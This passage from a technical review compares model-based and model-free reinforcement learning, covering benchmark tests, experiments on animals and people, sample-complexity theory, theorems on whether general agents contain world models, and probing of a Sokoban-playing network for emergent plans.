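| One-step Q-learning | Corridor | Corridor |
| Q-learning with enough replay | Stairs | Stairs |

The last row is a problem for the criterion because an agent that most researchers would call model-free passes both tests, as long as it has time to replay before it acts. A Q-learner with a buffer still has its record of the old step from the start to the landing. If it replays that step twice after the railing goes up, the value of the stairs rises from −1 to 4.5 and then to 7.25, and the robot climbs. It has to discard its records of old falls from the landing, but so does a planner that counts transitions.

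MuZero's result is hard to predict. When it searches from the start, it uses the hidden state that its dynamics function produces for "stairs", but its experience on the landing trains the hidden state that its representation function computes there. These two states need not match, so the search may not reflect what MuZero learned about the railing.

Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, turned the idea into a measurement for artificial agents. Their simplest environment is a 25-by-4 grid with a goal at each end. The agent first learns a task in which one goal gives a reward of 4 and the other gives 2. In the second task, the first goal's reward drops to 1. The agent initially trains on this task only in the area around that goal, which a one-way passage keeps it from leaving. It then trains on the whole grid, and the regret measures how much of this last training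 it needs before it heads for the goal with a reward of 2. An agent that switches immediately scores 0. The results below are in thousands of training steps, and the middle column is for agents that learned the second task from scratch.

| Method | From scratch | After the distant change |
|---|---|---|
| Counted model, full planning | 7.3 | 0 |
| The same, with 5 times as many states | 33.0 | 0 |
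| Counted model, one value update per step | 10.3 | 1.7 |
| The same, with 10 times as many states | 85.6 | 15.7 |
| Sarsa(λ), model-free | 30.1 | 14.9 |
| Q-learning | 68.3 | 39.5 |

The extra states differ only in a random variable that has no effect, so adding them simulates an agent that perceives its environment badly. With five times as many states, the full planner learns from scratch about as slowly as Sarsa(λ), a relative of Q-learning that passes credit back over several steps. Learning speed on a single task therefore doesn't distinguish the two methods, but their response to the distant change does.

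The agent in the fourth row learns a model by counting, as a textbook model-based agent does, but barely plans with it, and it scores slightly worse than the model-free Sarsa(λ). The test measures the model and the planning together, so a high regret doesn't show which is at fault. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) concludes that LoCA regret shows whether a method adapts but little else about model-based learning. It adds that the score depends considerably on settings such as the time allowed for reaching the goal, and that even an adaptive method may not score 0 where chance plays a part.

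A successor representation would probably do badly on this grid, even though only a reward changes. Its predicted visits assume the old policy, which headed for the first goal from almost everywhere. Even after a step in the other direction, it would predict that the agent turns back. The robot didn't have this problem because it makes only one choice.

### Experiments on animals and people

Psychologists ran tests of this kind long before anyone applied them to software. In a devaluation experiment, a rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes the food unattractive away from the lever, for example by pairing it with illness. If the rat presses less when it returns to the lever, it must have linked the lever to the food and the food to its new value. Rats often do press less, but after long training they tend to keep pressing out of habit. Edward Tolman argued in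 1948 that animals do more than repeat rewarded actions, based partly on rats that had learned the layout of a maze before it held any reward. Such latent learning need not involve step-by-step planning, and *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* models it without any.

In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a task that separates the two strategies on every trial. A person first chooses between two symbols. One leads to a pink screen 70 per cent of the time and to a blue screen otherwise, and the other does the reverse. On the second screen, the person chooses again and may win money. The chances of winning drift slowly, so the person has to keep learning.

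Trials with a rare transition are the informative ones. Suppose someone picks the "pink" symbol, lands on blue by chance and wins. A simple model-free learner picks the same symbol again because it led to a win, while a planner switches to the other symbol because it leads to blue more reliably.

Seventeen people did 201 trials each, and their choices showed a mix of model-free and model-based learning. A win made them more likely to repeat their first choice, but the size of this effect depended on whether the transition had been common or rare, a distinction that a pure model-free learner would ignore. When Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two strategies to each person's choices, the median weight was 61 per cent model-free and 39 per cent model-based. Brain scans of the participants showed that a signal in the ventral striatum, which neuroscientists had taken for a model-free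 prediction error, reflected both kinds of prediction, in proportions that matched people's choices. Daw and colleagues took this as evidence against a separate model-free learner in the brain.

The 39 per cent need not come from planning, though. The links between symbols and screens stay the same throughout the task and only the payoffs change, so a successor representation would do nearly as well as a planner. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* argues more generally that choices that look model-based can come from a model-free learning rule applied to a predictive representation.

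To separate these two explanations, experimenters have to change the links as well. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a design in which people learn two sequences of three pictures, each with a different reward at the end. They then see only the later part of each sequence, with either the rewards or the final pictures swapped, and say which starting picture they prefer. Either swap should reverse their preference. The reward swap corresponds to the robot's −5, and the picture swap to its railing.

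In one experiment with this design, 58 people played 20 games each. They changed their preferences more after a swap of rewards than after a swap of links, and more after either than in games where nothing changed. These results fit a mixture of planning and a successor representation. A pure planner would handle both swaps equally well, and a pure successor representation would miss the swapped links entirely. People also took longer to answer after the links had changed, as expected if they sometimes fell back on planning.

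Perhaps people learn more slowly about links than about rewards. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* simulates a planner that does so, with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for links. A second experiment had already included a relevant condition. Its 88 participants moved through the rooms of a castle, and in this condition a large new reward appeared in a room that their earlier choices had given them no reason to enter. Only a reward had changed, so a planner that learned slowly about links should have adapted easily. A successor representation would not adapt, because it predicts which rooms will be visited under the old choices. The odds that people switched to the better route were about half as high as after an ordinary change of reward, and close to the odds after a change of links.

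This is fairly good evidence that people store something like expected future visits. Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2025), in *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior*, point out that researchers had mostly assumed, rather than tested, how people learn these expectations. The evidence about what people do the rest of the time is weaker, because replaying old experience between trials could produce the same partial success as planning.

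*Accounting for multiscale processing in adaptive real-world decision-making via the hippocampus* argues that current experiments sometimes fail to measure how far an agent relies on model-free or model-based strategies, and calls for a review of the assumptions behind those experiments. Van Seijen and colleagues accept a similar limit for artificial agents. Designers can vary these agents in so many ways that labelling them model-free or model-based may stop being useful, and very different internal processes can produce the same behaviour.

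## How much experience each kind of agent needs

Engineers who choose a model-based method usually hope it will need less experience. *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Tu and Recht, 2019) describes a rule of thumb among practitioners that model-free methods need more samples but generally reach better policies, because they aren't affected by errors in a model. The usual explanation for why model-based methods need fewer samples is that a transition is informative whatever the goal. When a model-based robot falls on the landing, it learns about the risk of falling there, which is relevant to any errand, whereas a Q-learning robot learns only that the landing is worth less for its current errand.

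*Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) presents both that argument and one for the opposite view, that model-based agents need more experience. A model usually has more parameters than a value function, and an agent can waste data learning details that are irrelevant to the task. For a task with 1,000 states and 10 actions, the transition table is a thousand times as big as the Q table, so a model-based agent might seem to need about a thousand times as much experience.

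### Why a large model can need little data

In small environments, that estimate is badly wrong. A planner needs only the average value of the next state, Σ P(s'|s,a)V(s'), and it can estimate this average well from far fewer samples than it would need to estimate each transition probability accurately.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, makes this exact. Suppose the agent has N samples of what follows an action, and every value lies between 0 and V_max. For a given value function, the error in the estimated average is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

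V_max × √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))

The number of visits that is enough to estimate the average value accurately doesn't depend on the number of states. Suppose the landing led to 1,000 different places with equal probability, with values between 0 and 100. After 10,000 visits, the robot would have seen each place about ten times, so its estimate of each probability would typically be off by about a third of its true value. But with 99 per cent probability, its estimate of the average value would be within 1.7 of the truth.

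The planner's values come from the same samples, so they aren't fixed in advance as the inequality requires. Researchers took years to solve this problem. Chen and colleagues recount that the first proof that model-based learning is optimal, from 2013, required at least S²A/(1 − γ)² samples, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. For the example above with γ = 0.99, that is 100 billion. A later proof cut the threshold to SA/(1 − γ)², or 100 million, and work that began in 2020 removed it. The modern proof alters the environment at one state at a time, which makes the samples from that state independent of the values they multiply.

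By the same inequality, the number of samples a model needs grows slowly with the number of goals it serves. Covering k given value functions at once changes ln(2/δ) to ln(2k/δ), so at 99 per cent confidence, a hundred value functions need less than twice as many samples as one.

A Q-learner that knows a hundred goals in advance can keep a table for each one and update all of them after every step, which reduces the advantage of learning a model. A model still gives a clear advantage when the agent receives a new goal after it has finished gathering experience, unless the Q-learner has stored its past steps and can replay them with the new rewards.

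### What Q-learning pays for its maximum

The cleanest comparison uses a simulator that the agent can reset to any state, so that neither method has to explore. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and suppose the agent must come within ε of the optimal values. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Chen and colleagues give these sample counts:

model-based: SA/((1 − γ)³ε²)

Q-learning: SA/((1 − γ)⁴ε²)

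No algorithm can beat the first count in the hardest environments. The two differ by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), the effective horizon. For ε = 1, the counts for each action in each state are:

| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible value | 10 | 100 |
| Model-based | 1,000 | 1 million |
| Q-learning | 10,000 | 100 million |

Many environments are far easier than these worst cases. But researchers have constructed an environment with only four states and two actions in which plain Q-learning does learn this slowly under the usual step sizes, so the gap isn't the result of a loose proof.

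The gap appears only when the agent has at least two actions to choose from, which suggests that the missing model is not the cause. To evaluate a fixed policy, a model-free method called temporal-difference learning needs about S/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples, which is optimal. Its update is nearly the same as Q-learning's, but without the maximum over actions.

The maximum of several noisy value estimates tends to be too high. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. The larger estimate is 1 three times out of four and −1 otherwise, so it averages 0.5. Q-learning uses this inflated value in its target and passes it back to earlier states.

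A smaller step size α reduces the noise but slows learning. In the analysis, each update multiplies earlier errors by about 1 − α(1 − γ), so removing them takes on the order of 1/(α(1 − γ)) updates. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, evaluating a fixed policy needs a step size of about 10⁻⁴ and therefore about a million updates, while Q-learning needs a step size of about 10⁻⁶ and therefore about 100 million updates.

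Variance reduction is a partial remedy. The agent learns in phases and begins each one by computing a reference estimate of the values from a large batch of samples. During the phase, it uses fresh samples mainly to correct this estimate, and the corrections are less noisy than the full targets. The method reaches the optimal sample count for any ε up to 1.

This is only a partial solution, because ε = 1 is a demanding standard when values can reach 100. Meeting it takes about a million samples for each action in each state. If an error of 10 were acceptable, the model-based method would need only about 10,000, and Chen and colleagues know of no model-free method that is optimal at such coarse accuracy. The proven advantage of a model is therefore greatest when data are scarce. It remains an open question whether a model-free method can be optimal at every accuracy and still use less memory.

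These results cover tables, and mostly value-based methods. The theory of policy gradients and actor-critic methods, including PPO, is much less developed.

### When the agent has to explore

An agent that learns from live interaction must also reach the informative states itself. Theorists measure its performance by regret, the total return it loses over all its episodes compared with an optimal agent. In 2019, Tu and Recht gave the best known regret over T steps, in episodes of H steps each, as about √(H²SAT) for model-based methods and √(H³SAT) for the Q-learning of Jin and colleagues. Under these bounds, reducing the average loss per episode to ε takes about H³SA/ε² episodes for model-based methods and H⁴SA/ε² for Q-learning. The Q-learning figure is again larger by a factor of the horizon H, regardless of the number of states and actions.

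An efficient model-based explorer fits its transition table as usual but adds to each action's value a bonus that shrinks as the agent tries that action more often. Chen and colleagues explain the principle with slot machines, where an action has no later consequences. The agent pulls the machine with the highest plausible payout. The number of times it pulls a worse machine grows with the square of the ratio between the noise and that machine's gap in average payout from the best machine, times a logarithmic factor.

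For the robot's stairs, the standard deviation of the return is 33 and the gap to the corridor is 7, so the squared ratio is about 22. A model can't reduce this number, because both robots have to visit the landing repeatedly to learn the risk of a fall.

### Linear systems

Robots rarely have a small table of states. Tu and Recht compare the two kinds of learning on the linear quadratic regulator, a standard problem in control engineering. The state x is a list of n numbers, such as positions and speeds, and the action u is a list of d numbers, such as motor commands. The next state is

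x' = Ax + Bu + noise

where A and B are matrices that the agent doesn't know. The agent pays a cost that depends on the squares of the states and actions, and it tries to keep the total low.

To evaluate a fixed policy, the model-based method fits a matrix with n² entries that maps each state to the next, then calculates the values from it. The model-free method directly fits the value function, which has n(n + 1)/2 coefficients. The value function has fewer unknowns, but by Recht's count of equations, each step provides only one equation for it, compared with n for the model. With n = 100, the model has 10,000 unknowns and needs at least 100 steps, while the value function has 5,050 unknowns and needs at least 5,050 steps.

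The proved results show a similar pattern. After a long run of T steps, the expected squared error on a simple family of problems is about n²/T for the model-based method and at least about n³/T for the model-free one. The model-free method therefore needs about n times as much experience, even though the analysis supplies it with the true average cost.

For learning a policy, Tu and Recht compare a fitted model with REINFORCE under three baselines. The excess cost after N episodes of T steps is as follows, leaving out constants, with an example for n = 10, d = 5 and T = 100:

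| Method | Excess cost | Episodes needed, relative to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted model | nd/N | 1 |
| REINFORCE, almost no baseline | T²dn³/N | 1,000,000 |
| REINFORCE, exact value function as baseline | Tdn²/N | 1,000 |
| REINFORCE, exact advantages | d²n/N | 5 |

Much of the gap in the second row comes from noise that a good baseline removes. But the last row makes REINFORCE look better than it should, because an agent can calculate exact advantages only if it knows A and B. This version is therefore given information that the model-based agent had to learn.

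The model-based agent's advantage can't come from storing more numbers. For n = 10 and d = 5, the matrices A and B have 150 entries in total, while a Q function stored as a full matrix has 225.

The problem suits model-based learning unusually well. The environment is linear, so the fitted model becomes exact as data accumulate. The policy results also assume that motor commands carry no penalty and can cancel the predictable part of the next state in a single step, and they hold only as the number of episodes grows without limit. If a robot's joints had friction that no linear model could describe, some error would remain however long the robot practised. A policy gradient would avoid this lasting error because it doesn't rely on a model, which is the second half of the practitioners' rule of thumb.

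### An exponential gap

Sun and colleagues prove a far larger separation. They construct a family of up to 2^H environments that share a reward function and have episodes of H steps. A model-based algorithm that is given the family can find a nearly optimal policy in a number of episodes that grows polynomially in H, while any model-free algorithm, as they define it, needs a number that grows as 2^H. With fewer episodes, there is at least one environment in which the model-free algorithm has at least a one-in-three chance of producing a policy that falls short of the optimal one by more than half of the largest possible return.

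Such a gap can arise when an agent has to open a locked door. Suppose the door has a code of 20 binary digits, and the agent enters one digit per step. After each digit, a lamp turns green if the digit was right and red if it was wrong. The agent receives a reward only if the door opens at the end.

Each of the 1,048,576 possible codes gives one candidate model, which predicts the colour of the lamp after every digit. The agent enters any 20 digits and compares the lamp with the predictions. Only one candidate remains, so the agent opens the door in the second episode.

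A model-free agent could be given the optimal value function for each possible code and perceive the state only through these functions. Each function assigns 1 to a sequence of digits that matches its code so far, and 0 to any other. None of them depends on the lamp, because the lamp doesn't affect whether the door will open. Such an agent can't detect the lamp, so it has to try codes until one works, which takes more than 500,000 episodes on average.

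Sun and colleagues define a model-free algorithm as one that can access a state only through the outputs of a given set of value functions or policies. In a small tabular environment, these outputs identify the state, so no information is lost, but in a large environment they can leave out information the agent needs.

The theorem may not apply to a deep Q-network, which receives the whole camera image, including the lamp, and can represent far more functions than the million in the example. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a richer set of functions can reveal the state and avoid their lower bound. A Q-network that starts from scratch would still have trouble with the lock, because every reward is 0 until the door first opens and nothing in the training indicates that green is better than red. A network trained to predict the next image would receive an error signal from the lamp at every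 step.

The other assumption favours the model-based agent. Its candidate models have to include the true environment, whereas the model-free algorithm's candidates need only include the optimal values or policy. The first condition implies the second, because one can calculate the optimal values from the true model, but the reverse doesn't hold. If someone rewired the lamp in a way that no candidate model allowed for, the model-based agent could eliminate the correct code, while a value function that ignored the lamp would still be right.

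### When the rules are simpler than the values

The environments in this proof are factored, meaning that the state consists of separate variables and each depends on only a few others. Twenty variables with four values each give about a trillion states. If each variable depends on just one variable from the previous step, then for each action, a table of 4 × 4 = 16 probabilities describes how one variable changes, and 320 probabilities describe how all 20 change. The optimal values may not split into small tables like these, because a reward can depend on all the variables together.

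Models may also save experience because the rules of an environment can be simpler than their consequences. *On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) illustrates this with a row of n bits, which can be pictured as lamps. Each action switches two lamps, and the agent gets a reward when all the lamps are off. One sentence can describe the whole model, but the value of a state depends on whether the number of lit lamps is even. If it is odd, the agent can never turn them all off, since each action changes the number by two or leaves it the same.

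Checking whether a number is even is hard for some kinds of circuit. A circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number of layers can represent the rules with a modest number of gates, but it can't represent the optimal values unless the number of gates grows faster than any polynomial in the number of lamps. Zhu and colleagues extend the result to a wider class they call majority MDPs.

Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, object that this has little bearing on neural networks. Each unit adds up its inputs, so a reasonably sized network with a few layers can represent the values in those majority MDPs.

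In one of the harder cases they construct, the state contains a logic circuit, and each action calculates the output of one gate. The agent earns a reward if the circuit's final output is 1. The rules are simple, and so is an optimal policy, since the agent only has to work through the gates in a suitable order. But the value of the starting state depends on what the whole circuit will output. Under a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory, no network of fixed depth and reasonable size can represent these values for circuits of every size. In another class of environments, built from logic puzzles, the optimal policy is also hard to represent, and only the model is easy to represent.

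Both teams also looked for the pattern in ordinary benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues trained agents in five simulated robot environments, including a running half-cheetah and an inverted pendulum, then fitted small neural networks to the transitions, the rewards and the learned Q function. In all five, the relative error was much larger for the Q function than for the transitions or rewards. Feng and Zhong ran a similar experiment in four environments, with networks of several sizes and between 30,000 and 300,000 data points. The error was always largest for the values, smaller for the policy and smallest for the transitions and rewards.

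These tests provide only limited evidence about how well agents perform. They measure one-step predictions on states that a trained agent visits, but a planner chains predictions and may reach other states. The simulators also describe each robot by a short list of positions and speeds. A model working from camera images might also have to predict shadows and background movement.

A policy can also be easier to learn than a model. For example, a robot might have to cross a busy square where a traffic light stops everyone else when it turns green. The policy "cross on green" and the values are simple, but nobody could predict every pedestrian's path. A robot that tried to learn the full transition function would use most of its data on people who don't affect its choice. A value-equivalent model like MuZero's avoids much of this waste, but it may not help much with a new goal.

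### How much depends on the baseline

In experiments, model-based agents often need much less experience than model-free ones, but how much less depends heavily on which model-free method they are compared with. On half-cheetah, PETS, a model-based method, needed 125 times fewer samples than PPO but only 8 times fewer than soft actor-critic. PPO and soft actor-critic are both model-free, yet soft actor-critic needed about 16 times fewer samples than PPO, a larger gap than the one between PETS and soft actor-critic.

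Data reuse probably explains a good part of this. PPO needs fresh rollouts from its current policy, while soft actor-critic stores past steps and learns from each one many times. Comparing a model-based agent with PPO alone therefore doesn't separate the benefit of having a model from that of reusing data.

The Atari comparison by van Hasselt and colleagues, in which Rainbow with replay outscored the model-based SimPLe, comes closer to separating the two. Replay also needed less computation, since looking up an old step takes far less than predicting a new image. MuZero's later record makes clear that models can be useful on Atari, but this comparison shows that a poor model can help an agent less than replaying stored experience does.

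Dreamer 4 learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from a log of human play, without any live play of its own. At 20 actions per second, the log amounts to about 183 million steps, more than the 100 million that Dreamer 3 played itself. The two agents used different controls, so the numbers are only roughly comparable. Still, when human play is counted, Dreamer 4 used less live interaction but not less experience overall.

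Learning from a fixed log can be a very good choice for tasks like driving or surgery, where records of human performance already exist and a beginner's mistakes would be dangerous. But the log has to cover what the agent needs to know. Chen and colleagues describe caution about actions the log covers poorly as the guiding principle for this kind of learning, in contrast to the optimism that drives live exploration.

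### When a model only moves the cost

A sample count leaves out the computation an agent does between samples. The algorithm that Sun and colleagues analyse may have to choose among exponentially many candidate models, and their theorem limits the number of episodes but not the computing time. Planning in factored environments is NP-hard, so probably no fast method works for all of them, and an agent that has learned all 320 numbers in the example above may still be unable to work out what to do.

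Whether this exchange is worthwhile depends on how slow or risky each real step is. The robot's trips take minutes and sometimes end in a fall, so it is worth an hour of computing to save a hundred trips. In a video game that runs thousands of steps per second, running the game itself may take less computing than running a neural network that imitates it. Random search can then do well even though it ignores most of what happens in an episode.

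For language models, the value of learning or simulating the environment depends on the task. When the agent only writes text, the engineers already know the transition function, so learning it doesn't reduce the experience the agent needs. Grading is often the expensive part, and a learned reward model can replace some of the human judgements. When the agent uses tools, real steps can be slow or irreversible, so it helps to replace some of them with simulated ones, as in *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated*. The agent may need just as many steps as before, but it can take them without sending a real email or deleting a real file.

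## Whether an agent trained without a model can contain one

A policy has an implicit world model if it holds information about the transition function without having been trained to predict transitions. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't need a model, because the world is its own best model and an agent can keep checking what has happened. Since then, some researchers have tried to prove what a competent agent must have learned, while others have searched trained networks for predictions and plans.

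### Agents that can follow many instructions

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that is good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned the transition probabilities of its environment. The proof relies on assumptions about the environment, the goals and the agent.

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and its transition probabilities never change. The agent sees the full state. Some sequence of actions can take it from any state to any other.

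The agent receives instructions instead of rewards. A goal is a series of sub-goals in a fixed order, such as "get to the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher". Each sub-goal specifies states or actions to bring about now, at the next step or eventually. The number of sub-goals is the goal's depth, n. An instruction may also offer alternatives, such as telling a maintenance robot to either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault.

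The agent's policy deterministically maps an instruction and the history so far to an action. For every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is the failure rate. If the best possible robot could deal with the faulty machine with probability 0.8, an agent with δ = 0.04 must succeed with probability at least 0.768. The agent can be built or trained in any way.

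Under these assumptions, someone who can only give the agent instructions and watch its actions can calculate an estimate P̂ of any transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.04, the error is at most about 0.10 at goal depth n = 50 and 0.03 at n = 500. Longer goals can make up for poor performance. At n = 500, the error is still at most about 0.10 for an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.9).

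The guarantee is weak for rare events. For P = 0.001, δ = 0.04 and n = 50, the bound is 0.0065, more than six times the probability. Such an agent may not have learned whether an event happens once in a thousand attempts or never, and many serious accidents are about that rare.

### How a choice reveals a probability

Suppose a door opens with probability 0.3 each time a robot pushes it, and then swings shut again. Someone tells the robot to push the door ten times, but first to either beep or flash a lamp. If it beeps, it succeeds when the door opens at most k times. If it flashes the lamp, it succeeds when the door opens more than k times. The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so it can only improve its chance of success by choosing the likelier outcome, and the beep or flash shows which one it chose.

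| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Flash |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Flash |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Beep |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Beep |

As k rises, an optimal robot switches from flashing to beeping at k = 3, so an observer estimates the probability at 3/10. A moderately bad robot would lead to the same estimate. Beeping at k = 2 would cut its chance of success from 62 to 38 per cent, a failure rate of 0.38 relative to the optimal robot, so any robot with a lower failure rate must also switch at k = 3.

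An instruction with m attempts has a depth of 2m + 1, so the error bound is √[P(1 − P)/(m(1 − δ))]. For an optimal agent, the bound equals the standard error from pushing the door m times and counting the successes, so questioning the agent is about as informative as doing the experiment.

These instructions only work because they cover many attempts. Suppose the robot only ever has to achieve something at the next step. To open a door, it needs to know whether pushing or pulling works more often, but pushing is the right choice whether the two chances of success are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal policy for such immediate goals puts no limits on the value of any transition probability. Such an agent may have a world model but doesn't need one, which matters for proposals to use short horizons as a safeguard.

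They tested their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from recordings of random behaviour, and those trained on longer recordings could handle deeper goals. At every depth tested, each agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions for any δ below 1. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which an agent's average failure rate was at most 0.04. So the method can also recover an environment's probabilities from an agent that is good on average, at least in a small environment.

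An agent needs to know less to handle new goals than to handle changes to its environment. If a lamp and a buzzer always come on together, an agent can pursue any goal without knowing which one triggers the other. But if someone disconnects the lamp, the agent needs to know this to predict whether the buzzer will still sound.

### Agents that act at random or see only part of the state

Most reinforcement learning agents choose their actions partly at random, and many see only part of the state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases.

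For agents that act at random, the failure rate has to be below one half. A robot that tosses a coin to decide between beeping and flashing succeeds half the time, however often the door opens. The better option succeeds at most 100% of the time, so the robot's failure rate is never above 0.5, and its choices carry no information about the door. The error bound is also looser, at about 0.18 for depth 51 and 0.04 for depth 501 when P = 0.5 and δ = 0.04.

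The extension to partial observation covers even an agent that sees exactly the same thing in every state. This is possible because the goals have no deadline. A robot that wanders at random will eventually have pushed the door ten times, so the only decision that requires knowledge is whether to beep or flash at the start. The robot may even achieve its goal without detecting that it has. Cifuentes points out that the result fails if the goals refer only to what the agent can observe, since an agent that always sees the same thing could then be optimal without knowing anything about the environment. The result might also fail if the agent were penalized for taking longer, as it is in most practical tasks.

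Cifuentes also shows that much simpler instructions are enough, each with only two alternatives. For example, one can ask the robot to choose between getting the door to open once and getting it to stay shut s times in a row. If the door's true probability of opening is 0.3, an optimal robot chooses three failures in a row (probability 0.343) over one opening, but chooses one opening over four failures (probability 0.240). These two choices show that the probability of opening is between 0.276 and 0.318.

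An agent may also not know which environment it is in. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) prove in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* that if two environments call for different actions in the same state, and any good policy must pass through that state, then a nearly optimal agent's memory must differ between the two environments.

Yamin and colleagues tested agents in a corridor that ends in a fork. The agent has to reach the end of either the upper or the lower arm, and in some episodes the "up" and "down" controls are swapped without any sign of it. The researchers trained several Q-learning networks, with eight runs of each, and then trained a separate decoder to predict from the agent's internal activations what an action at the fork would lead to.

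| Agent | Success | Decoder's errors | Errors when ignoring the activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 19% | 28% | 28% |
| Last three steps | 88% | 33% | 47% |
| Recurrent memory of states | 75% | 17% | 46% |
| Recurrent memory of states and actions | 78% | 28% | 48% |

Guessing at the fork would succeed half the time, but the agent without memory did worse because it often stayed there until time ran out. When the agents with memory first reached the fork, their activations held no information about whether the controls were swapped, since nothing in the corridor depends on the controls. After an agent had tried one arm and come back, a simple classifier could determine this from its activations with 97 to 100 per cent accuracy.

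This is direct evidence that model-free training can produce an agent that holds information about transitions, although here the information is a single fact about the controls. Yamin and colleagues also prove more generally that one can decode the local transition probabilities from an agent's memory if the memory is good enough to predict the values of certain test goals. But each of those values is an average over the possible next states, so requiring the memory to predict them comes close to assuming the conclusion.

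### What the theorem assumes

Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove the policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A robot could have an enormous table that lists the right action for every instruction and history. An observer could use the same method to calculate the door's probability of 0.3 from the choices in this table, although the robot only looks up entries and never predicts anything.

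The method also recovers the true probabilities, which may differ from what the agent "believes". Recovering those beliefs requires assuming that the agent acts nearly optimally given them.

A more basic limitation is that the theorem assumes broad competence and doesn't show that any training method produces it. The instructions about the door are almost direct questions about its probability, so naturally an agent needs to know that probability to follow them well. It is less clear that ordinary errands require this knowledge. Some involve similar choices, such as whether to attempt a repair or look for an engineer, and Richens and colleagues expect that other sets of simple tasks would also be enough. But the theorem doesn't cover a robot with a single errand. Its rule "at the start, take the corridor" is right for every risk of a fall above 3.6 per cent, so nobody can work out from the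 rule that the actual risk is 10 per cent.

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) raise the related objection that an imperfect agent can't keep to one failure rate as goals get deeper. They prove this for any non-optimal, deterministic policy that depends only on the current state and the goal. For example, if a flaw reduces the agent's chance of success by 1 per cent at each sub-goal and these losses multiply, the agent has only 37 per cent of the best possible chance left after 100 sub-goals. Choosing ever deeper goals therefore can't make the estimate arbitrarily accurate while δ stays fixed.

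Lu and colleagues propose assessing each transition separately, because an agent may understand a few decisive steps well, such as picking up a key and opening a door, and be quite wrong about places it never needs. They certify a transition when the agent's choices fit its true probability. In a maze of 625 cells, agents reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both were at certified transitions, but often got stuck in loops when they had to use a pen and paper at uncertified ones.

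However, the procedure needs the true probability, or a good estimate of it, to decide which transitions to certify. The low error on certified transitions is therefore partly a result of selection, and one can use the procedure to check an agent's knowledge but not to learn from it. The agents in these experiments also planned with an explicit model made from counts, so the experiments test how well one can recover a model known to exist and provide no evidence about model-free training. For transitions outside the certified set, Lu and colleagues prove that a wrong model can fit the agent's behaviour as well as the true one.

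Finally, the theorem doesn't cover irreversible harm, because it assumes that the agent can get from every state to every other. The robot example violates this assumption, because a fall ends the episode. The proof relies on repeated attempts, and a robot that breaks when it falls can't fall three times in ten climbs. Richens and colleagues suggest that a risk of death might force an agent to succeed without repeated attempts, and therefore to learn a model. But death is irreversible, so their proof doesn't cover environments where the agent can die.

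Other instructions might avoid this problem. One could ask an optimal robot to choose between reaching the charger by the stairs and getting the door to open at least once in s pushes. The door succeeds with probability 0.88 for six pushes and 0.92 for seven, so if the robot chose the stairs over six pushes but seven pushes over the stairs, its chance of a safe climb would be between those numbers. But this again assumes a robot that already chooses well, and doesn't explain how it could learn the risk without falling.

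### A network that learned to plan in Sokoban

Studies of a network that plays Sokoban provide a different kind of evidence, because the researchers could look for plans directly and change them. In Sokoban, the player moves boxes onto targets in a small warehouse by pushing them. The player can't pull a box, so a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained the network for 250 million steps on 8-by-8 boards with four boxes.

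The network's design, called DRC, dates from 2019. It has three layers, each storing 32 numbers for every square of the board, and runs through all three three times before each move. It has no explicit world model and no built-in search. Even so, DRC agents had outperformed MuZero at Sokoban, and they solved more puzzles when given extra time before their first move. This looked like planning, but it could also have come from good rules of thumb. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

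They looked for plans with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from weighted sums of a network's activations. One kind of probe predicted, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if ever. Another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. In the main version, each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for that square.

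After training on 3,000 episodes, the probes did far better on new episodes than similar probes that received the board itself. This suggests that the network had computed its future moves and the probes only decoded them. Across a whole board, the predictions mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps at the start, the predictions became more accurate during the wait, as one would expect if the network was improving its plan.

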